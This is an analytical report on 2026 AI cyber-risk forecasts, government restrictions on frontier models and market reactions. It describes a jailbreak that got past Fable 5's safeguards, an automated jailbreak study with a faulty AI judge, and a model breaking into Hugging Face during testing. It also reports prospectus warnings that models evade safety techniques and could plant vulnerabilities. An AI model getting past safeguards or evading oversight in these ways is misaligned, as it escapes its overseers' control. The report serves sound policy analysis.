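On 22 June 2026, six officials signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*, by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The officials thought the best AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months.

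Nobody can score the first of these claims, because the officials gave no probability and did not say what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the claim to mean that advanced hacking ability would be widely available within the year. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) took it to mean that people could soon use powerful models in attacks, which Chinese spies had already done in 2025.

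The claim about outdated assumptions has better support. If the time horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so a company that reviews its risks annually could be preparing for much weaker models than it faces. The officials cited no such figures, and CyberScoop noted that they didn't refer to any secret sources either.

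The NCSC gave more detailed advice on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told all organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers any analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The table compares the two sets of advice.

| | Five Eyes, June | NCSC, December |
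|---|---|---|
| Internet exposure | Limit unnecessary connections and isolate systems that don't need them | Disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet and put much of the rest behind a login |
| Software updates | Install them faster | Install them "within hours (rather than days)" on exposed systems |
| Old systems | Deal with unsupported ones | Take them offline |
| Logins | Strong authentication and regular reviews of who has access | Passkeys, which replace passwords, or a second login step where passkeys won't work |
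| Break-ins | Assume they will happen and test response plans | Watch continuously for signs of them and rehearse the response |

Both bodies acknowledged that little of this was new. The main change is installing updates within hours, which is also the most demanding item on the list because many organisations test updates before trusting them.

Zero Energy gives less support to the NCSC's first priority, securing the systems an organisation exposes to the internet, than to some of the other advice. Zorz reports that a configuration error let the models skip the outward-facing machines. The case for securing exposed systems comes instead from *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), which reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

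The NCSC called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It did not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into hardened organisations. The warning is clear enough for a company's board to act on, but too vague to score. The government's probability scale defines "likely" as 55% to 75% but does not include "possible", and "a proportion" could mean 2% of networks or 60%.

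The NCSC also judged that open-weight models would "likely" have comparable ability during 2027. KBY Technologies cites an open-weight lag of four to six months, which, counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, gives a date between January and March 2027. The NCSC's estimate is cautious because it extends to December.

Only part of what officials warned about has happened so far. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates as AI found more flaws. Software makers issued fixes at record rates in the three months after the Five Eyes statement, but Martin found no comparable rise in attacks. Three months is a short time, and the fixes may have prevented attacks. A timeline of "months" will be hard to defend if attacks still haven't risen by late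 2027.

British officials nevertheless expect the threat to grow. Dave Chismon, another senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that attacks would probably increase because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. In an open letter, UK ministers told business leaders that "the trajectory is clear" and that they should plan for rapid growth in AI ability over the next year. The ministers cited AISI as their source of independent assessments, although AISI declines to treat its trend as a prediction. Their approach is sensible for planning, because being unprepared for rapid growth would do much more harm than preparing unnecessarily.

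### The executive order on early access

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber ability of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross that threshold.

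The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences first. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

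A draft from May reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took less than two days. If a model solves all the existing tests, though, 30 days is too short to build a harder one, since AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

The order cites no test result or forecast, and the tests it calls for are secret. The secrecy is reasonable, because developers can't train their models on secret tasks and published tasks might teach attackers something. But officials could describe the threshold without revealing the tasks, which would let outsiders compare it with OpenAI's "Critical" level or AISI's results. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration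 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Saturation is a problem for secret tests too. In July Constantin quoted Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, which reported that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". Even if the NSA keeps adding harder tasks, a fixed threshold will cover more models as ability grows, including cheap ones and eventually open ones, for which early access achieves little. The NSA would then have to keep raising the threshold or accept that it covers almost every model.

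Other parts of the order would help even if the forecasts were wrong. The order told the Treasury and other agencies to create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. The NCSC had predicted in 2025 that organisations like these would fall behind.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

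Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

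A test by Amazon apparently prompted the ban. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. According to the statement, Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

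Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but CyberScoop also wrote that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon's report described. The government's account comes mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but could not establish why. Proof of such use would have been a much stronger reason for the ban than Amazon's test. Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspected use.

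The government could justify the ban on grounds of ability only by showing that the underlying model was unusually dangerous and that the jailbreak gave people access to its dangerous abilities. There was plenty of public evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". The published evidence on the jailbreak was thin. A jailbreak that produces only what weaker models produce freely shows that the safeguards have gaps, and an attacker might find a larger one, but it does not show that someone could use that jailbreak to obtain Mythos's full ability.

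Anthropic admitted that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it expected someone to eventually find one that worked broadly. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. That seems right if the jailbreak was narrow, but outsiders had no way to check whether it was.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work on standards and report malicious activity, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler,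 Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the regulation of offensive AI.

Anthropic also added a filter that blocks more harmless requests than before. The company reports that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the department's experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had led to the ban, though they could have considered them strong overall and weak at the one point Amazon found.

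Some critics doubted that the model's ability was the real reason for the ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the ban continued the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, but Sacks denied this. Outsiders can't settle the question without the evidence. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such bans could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. That would also hurt forecasting, because AISI, CAISI and METR all depend on companies for early access and internal data.

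### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory pre-approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described the administration as repeatedly intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

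An official told Axios in mid-June that any future model above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before its release. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol meets that description depends on the test. It scored about the same as Anthropic's Mythos models on The Last Ones and ExploitGym, but far below them on Booz Allen's index. "Mythos level" is therefore too vague a threshold unless officials name the tests they use.

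The restriction on GPT-5.6 did less damage than the one on Fable 5, because it made OpenAI's customers wait for a new model rather than taking away one they already used. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allied countries can no longer count on American models for their cyber defence, and should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They add that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings that a country can fix without the best AI.

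### European powers

The European Union's AI Act has imposed obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from a developer, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability, as Riegler and colleagues explain. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet their obligations, which includes large-scale cyberattacks among the risks they should assess.

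This is closer to what Anthropic asked for in June, when it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. But officials with the legal power to evaluate a model still need to know how to interpret the result. The AI Act also requires systems in a separate "high-risk" category to withstand attempts to manipulate them, but it doesn't define how well they must do so. The EU has postponed that requirement until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

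### Does it make sense to restrict a single model?

The argument for acting on forecasts is that proof of harm comes too late. Well-documented attacks usually involve an earlier generation of models, and no one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Most errors in forecasts of hacking ability in 2026 were underestimates, so officials who waited for certainty would have been further behind than they expected. Restrictions also give defenders time, and the record number of fixes since June suggests that software makers are using it.

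People who accept the forecast can still disagree about policy. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House homeland security committee, said in response to the Five Eyes statement that China was months, "if not now weeks", from matching American AI. He concluded that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure needed access to advanced American models to find their own weaknesses first. Stratfor's analysts feared that limits on release would slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

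The joint test of Kimi K3 in July suggests how long a restriction might remain useful. The open-weight model completed The Last Ones about three months after the first closed model did. On ExploitBench, however, it did not use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable closed models did so with an average of 20. The ability to move through a weakly defended network had begun to spread within months, but the ability to develop complete exploits had not, so a restriction aimed at exploit development would remain useful for longer.

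Riegler and colleagues object that a model's ability depends heavily on the software around it, called a scaffold. Their system, which used a very small open model with 1.2 billion parameters, found all nine flaws planted in a program. When they removed the parts that people had built by hand, the same model found none by a strict check and two by a looser one. They also cite a study in which a single model's score on a set of 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. With an improved scaffold, an open-weight model in that study found ten unknown flaws in a real browser. The search ran for seven days on 192 graphics processors, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which a state could obtain but most novices could not.

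Riegler and colleagues' own experiment is less persuasive than the browser result, because the flaws were planted in one program and people had built much of the relevant knowledge into the system. It shows that a score credited to a model can be due to its scaffold, but not that a tiny model with a good scaffold can replace Mythos. Zero Energy is evidence that the model also matters a great deal, because GPT-6 Astra solved it and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Riegler and colleagues partly accept this, since they call restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient.

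They also found that tests of safeguards can mislead. They ran 225 automated jailbreak attempts against each of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They then compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of a person who read every response the judge had counted as a success.

| Model | Successes according to the AI judge | Responses with usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|
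| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |

The judge had counted carefully worded refusals from Claude as successes. Only one researcher read the responses, and that researcher kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide also scored GPT-4o as much worse, though they did not give Claude a score of exactly zero. An official who saw only the first column would think both models had serious problems, and might restrict the wrong one.

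A better measure would record how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do. After the ban, Anthropic proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 that does this. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time with a similar scaffold and no extra expertise. If Anthropic and CyberScoop described Amazon's finding correctly, it would probably have scored zero. Anthropic has a stake in how governments score jailbreaks, so an independent body should set the scale. But the comparison with existing tools is the right one, because without it a government can't tell whether a ban would keep anything from an attacker.

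Restrictions on release also do not cover what happens before release. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face break-in on the way OpenAI ran its test, including its failure to isolate the models. Limiting who may buy a finished model would not have prevented the break-in, but rules on how companies contain and monitor their models during testing might have, without taking anything away from customers.

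Riegler and colleagues want whoever builds the scaffold to be responsible for assessing the whole system. The AI Act assigns duties to those who provide, deploy, distribute or import AI, and someone who builds an attack system around another company's model doesn't clearly fit any of these roles. Requiring scaffold builders to assess their systems would give regulators better information about legitimate security companies. Criminals would ignore the requirement, so governments would still have to decide which models criminals can get.

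## How investors and the public receive the forecasts

Investors also have to judge AI's abilities before anyone can check the forecasts, and they act much faster than governments. Twice in early 2026, shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply on news about Anthropic's models, each time before outsiders had time to test the product.

### Two falls in cybersecurity shares

On 20 February, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) describes it as a limited preview for business customers. The announcement came at 1 p.m. in New York, and cybersecurity shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). JFrog, which helps companies manage the components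 their software is built from, fell the most, and CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* puts its loss that day at nearly 25%.

Cybersecurity stocks fell a second time on 27 March, after Fortune reported that an unsecured data store had exposed details of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet released. The figures in the table come from CSIS, Benzinga, Suresh (2026, *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*), ShareCompare (2026) and Kumaresan (2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). The March figures are from that morning's trading, so the falls by the close may have been larger or smaller.

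| Company | 20 February | 23 February | From the announcement to 24 February | Morning of 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | nearly 8% | about 11% | nearly 17% | 5.4% |
| Okta | over 9% | about 6% | 13% | 6% |
| Zscaler | – | about 11% | 11% | 5.6% |
| Palo Alto Networks | – | – | 8.6% | 5.5% |

The February losses lasted for at least three trading days. CrowdStrike's first two daily falls compound to

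1 − 0.92 × 0.89 ≈ 18%

which is about the same as its total loss by 24 February. The selling had probably eased by then, but the shares had not recovered.

Anthropic's tool was only one cause of the sell-off. Palo Alto Networks had reported disappointing profits earlier that week and lowered its forecast for the year, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. The tool also does a different job from most of the products sold by the companies whose shares fell. Okta, for example, manages employees' logins, which a program that finds flaws in code doesn't replace. Barclays told clients that the sell-off "seems incongruent" and that it did not see the tool as a competitor to any company it covered.

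Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* described the market's reaction as both accurate and overreaching. It identified the fall in JFrog's shares as the clearest signal, because JFrog sells specialised controls that AI agents now directly threaten. Investors seem to have had some reason to sell JFrog, but much less reason to sell security stocks in general.

In March, analysts disagreed about what a better model would mean for the security industry. The investment bank Stephens said a model like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security, in which case security companies should sell more. Another bank, Berenberg, expected only incremental advances and said the abilities under discussion were "not new in principle". Berenberg underestimated the advance. Within weeks, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last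 Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

Investors who sold because they expected a big jump in hacking ability were therefore right about the model, though they may have been wrong about the shares. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about both what AI can do and who will make money from it, and only the first is relevant to the forecasts. The fall in prices added no independent evidence even about what AI can do, because the investors had learned of the jump from Anthropic's own leaked material.

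### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to give a fuller account of its prospects because it planned to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, is a preliminary prospectus that does not yet include a share price. It presents coding automation as both an advantage and a danger.

Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" to mean that each version of Claude helps build the next. According to Montoro, the prospectus says that Claude already takes part in experiments, prepares training data, runs automated evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. Anthropic credits the loop with improvements that let it train and run models with less computing power, and considers the loop one of the greatest structural advantages in the field.

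Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the loop as the company's core business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anyone who buys the shares is then betting partly on the automation of AI research, whose timing the AI Futures Project tries to forecast. The headline figure, that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, is little help in judging that bet because, as Montoro notes, the prospectus omits how much of this code goes into use without changes by a person. An investor would need to know that to estimate how much labour the code saves.

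The danger comes from the same reliance on Claude. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that it could lose sight of its own operations as Claude does more of the engineering. A model that behaved badly inside the company could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. Investors therefore can't count on the company noticing such behavior in time.

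In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that attackers have already used AI to find flaws, write malware and avoid detection. It admits that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the cost of a catastrophic AI incident.

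The quoted warnings give no probabilities or dates, so nobody can score them as forecasts. Their length is also a poor guide to how likely the company thinks they are. Risk factors take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, but shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk, so its lawyers have a reason to include everything. The specific admissions are more informative, because a company gains little from telling buyers of its shares that people have already got past its safeguards.

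### Reading too much into a chart

METR's time-horizon chart has reached many people who are not investors. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how different readers interpret it. Technology optimists cite it as a sign that AI will soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can do. People worried about AI safety see it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The chart does not measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely AI is to take over.

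METR's staff have tried to correct these readings. The journalist Derek Thompson recounts that one of them, Sydney Von Arx, told the magazine that "people are reading too much into the graph". In January, METR (2026) called it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of a horizon of months or years. The tasks METR uses to measure horizons are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months requires collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might complete a long solo project but work poorly with others.

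The most consequential misreading concerns reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, carries the argument that a 50% success rate suits a programmer who checks the results but not a business that sends them straight to customers, which might need 95% to 99.9%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, for which β was about 0.57. At 95% reliability the odds are 19 to 1, so the horizon is

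16 hours ÷ 2^(ln 19 ÷ 0.57) ≈ 27 minutes

At 99.9% the same formula gives about 13 seconds, though that figure shouldn't be taken literally because METR's tasks can't measure such high reliability. But a model may fit a headline about a "16-hour" AI even though a manager finds it can't be trusted alone with a one-hour job.

Thompson concluded from the chart that AI will probably be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less important to the economy than most enthusiasts predict. METR doesn't measure how chaotic AI will be, but the reliability figures fit the prediction about the economy, at least for businesses that can't afford to have people check the work.

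Forecast dates are just as easy to misread. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model moved full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because the forecasters corrected their own earlier work. In November 2026 they moved their dates much earlier, mainly in response to new evidence. Someone who sees only the dates could easily mistake the first change for a response to slow progress, and can't tell that the second was based more on new evidence about AI. The November dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing development, a condition that headlines can easily omit.

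It is harder to tell what the wider public thinks of the forecasts. At the end of 2025, 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, but the question was about priorities, and someone could expect AI to replace most programmers and still name the cost of living. The question also combines AI hacking with every other worry about technology. To learn what people believe about the forecasts, a pollster would have to ask about a specific event and date, such as an AI-run attack that cuts off a city's water before 2029.

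Public attention can rise quickly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes a week in which fears of extinction spread well beyond the industry, including to the singer Sheryl Crow. They spread after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". The warning was about AI in general, and neither a time horizon nor a test on a cyber range can confirm it.

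### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is very good. The State of AI argues that warnings of existential risk did Anthropic little harm for five years and helped it stand out as the safety-conscious company. Warnings about hacking raise the same suspicion that they serve as marketing. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, Fortune (2026) recalled that OpenAI had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a much weaker model, for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI at the time.

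Outside tests are the best evidence against the charge that the danger is invented. AISI and Booz Allen both found that Mythos could take over simulated company networks, and AISI later found the same of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither organisation sells the models. The tests are weaker evidence against the charge that companies exaggerate, since no one has shown that either model can beat a well-defended organisation with people watching its network. They also can't show a company's motives, because an accurate warning can still be good advertising.

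Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defensive security work at around 40 organisations, and the revenue it gave up is some evidence about its motive. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If a general release would have raised second-quarter revenue by a tenth, the restriction cost roughly $390 million a month, which is a lot to pay for publicity. But the tenth is only an assumption, and the true cost may have been much lower if Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer a large new model to everyone. Mowshowitz thinks the company will need more computing power than the roughly $800 billion worth it has already committed to buy.

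Warnings can also bring trouble with governments. In June, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, the Commerce Department's ban on foreign access led it to take its two best models offline. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026). A company that kept quiet about its models' hacking ability might have attracted less scrutiny.

OpenAI's losses from restricting Astra are weaker evidence against the marketing charge. It restricted only the model's most dangerous abilities, so it gave up fewer sales than Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, and it kept whatever prestige the "Critical" rating brought. OpenAI did make a real sacrifice by pausing some training in August, but the case against the marketing charge rests mostly on Astra's test results.

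Other critics instead accuse the companies of playing down the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus does so "quite a lot", treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage that ABC News quotes supports his point, since it says only that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

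Companies can also understate a risk because they have misjudged it, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face. This leaves the public as badly informed as if the company had understated the risk deliberately.

The two charges are compatible, because a company speaks differently to different audiences. A dangerous model may impress customers, while investors want to hear that the danger is under control. The State of AI points out that a prospectus is a legal statement, so a company is liable for what it writes there in a way that it isn't for what it says in an interview. That should make the company more careful in a prospectus, though legal wording can also make a serious risk sound routine.

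Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did too. A month later the company paused general release of new frontier models without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that it was more willing to slow down alone than he had inferred. Future shareholders will find it hard to overturn such a decision, because a special share held by the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust will be able to choose most of the board.
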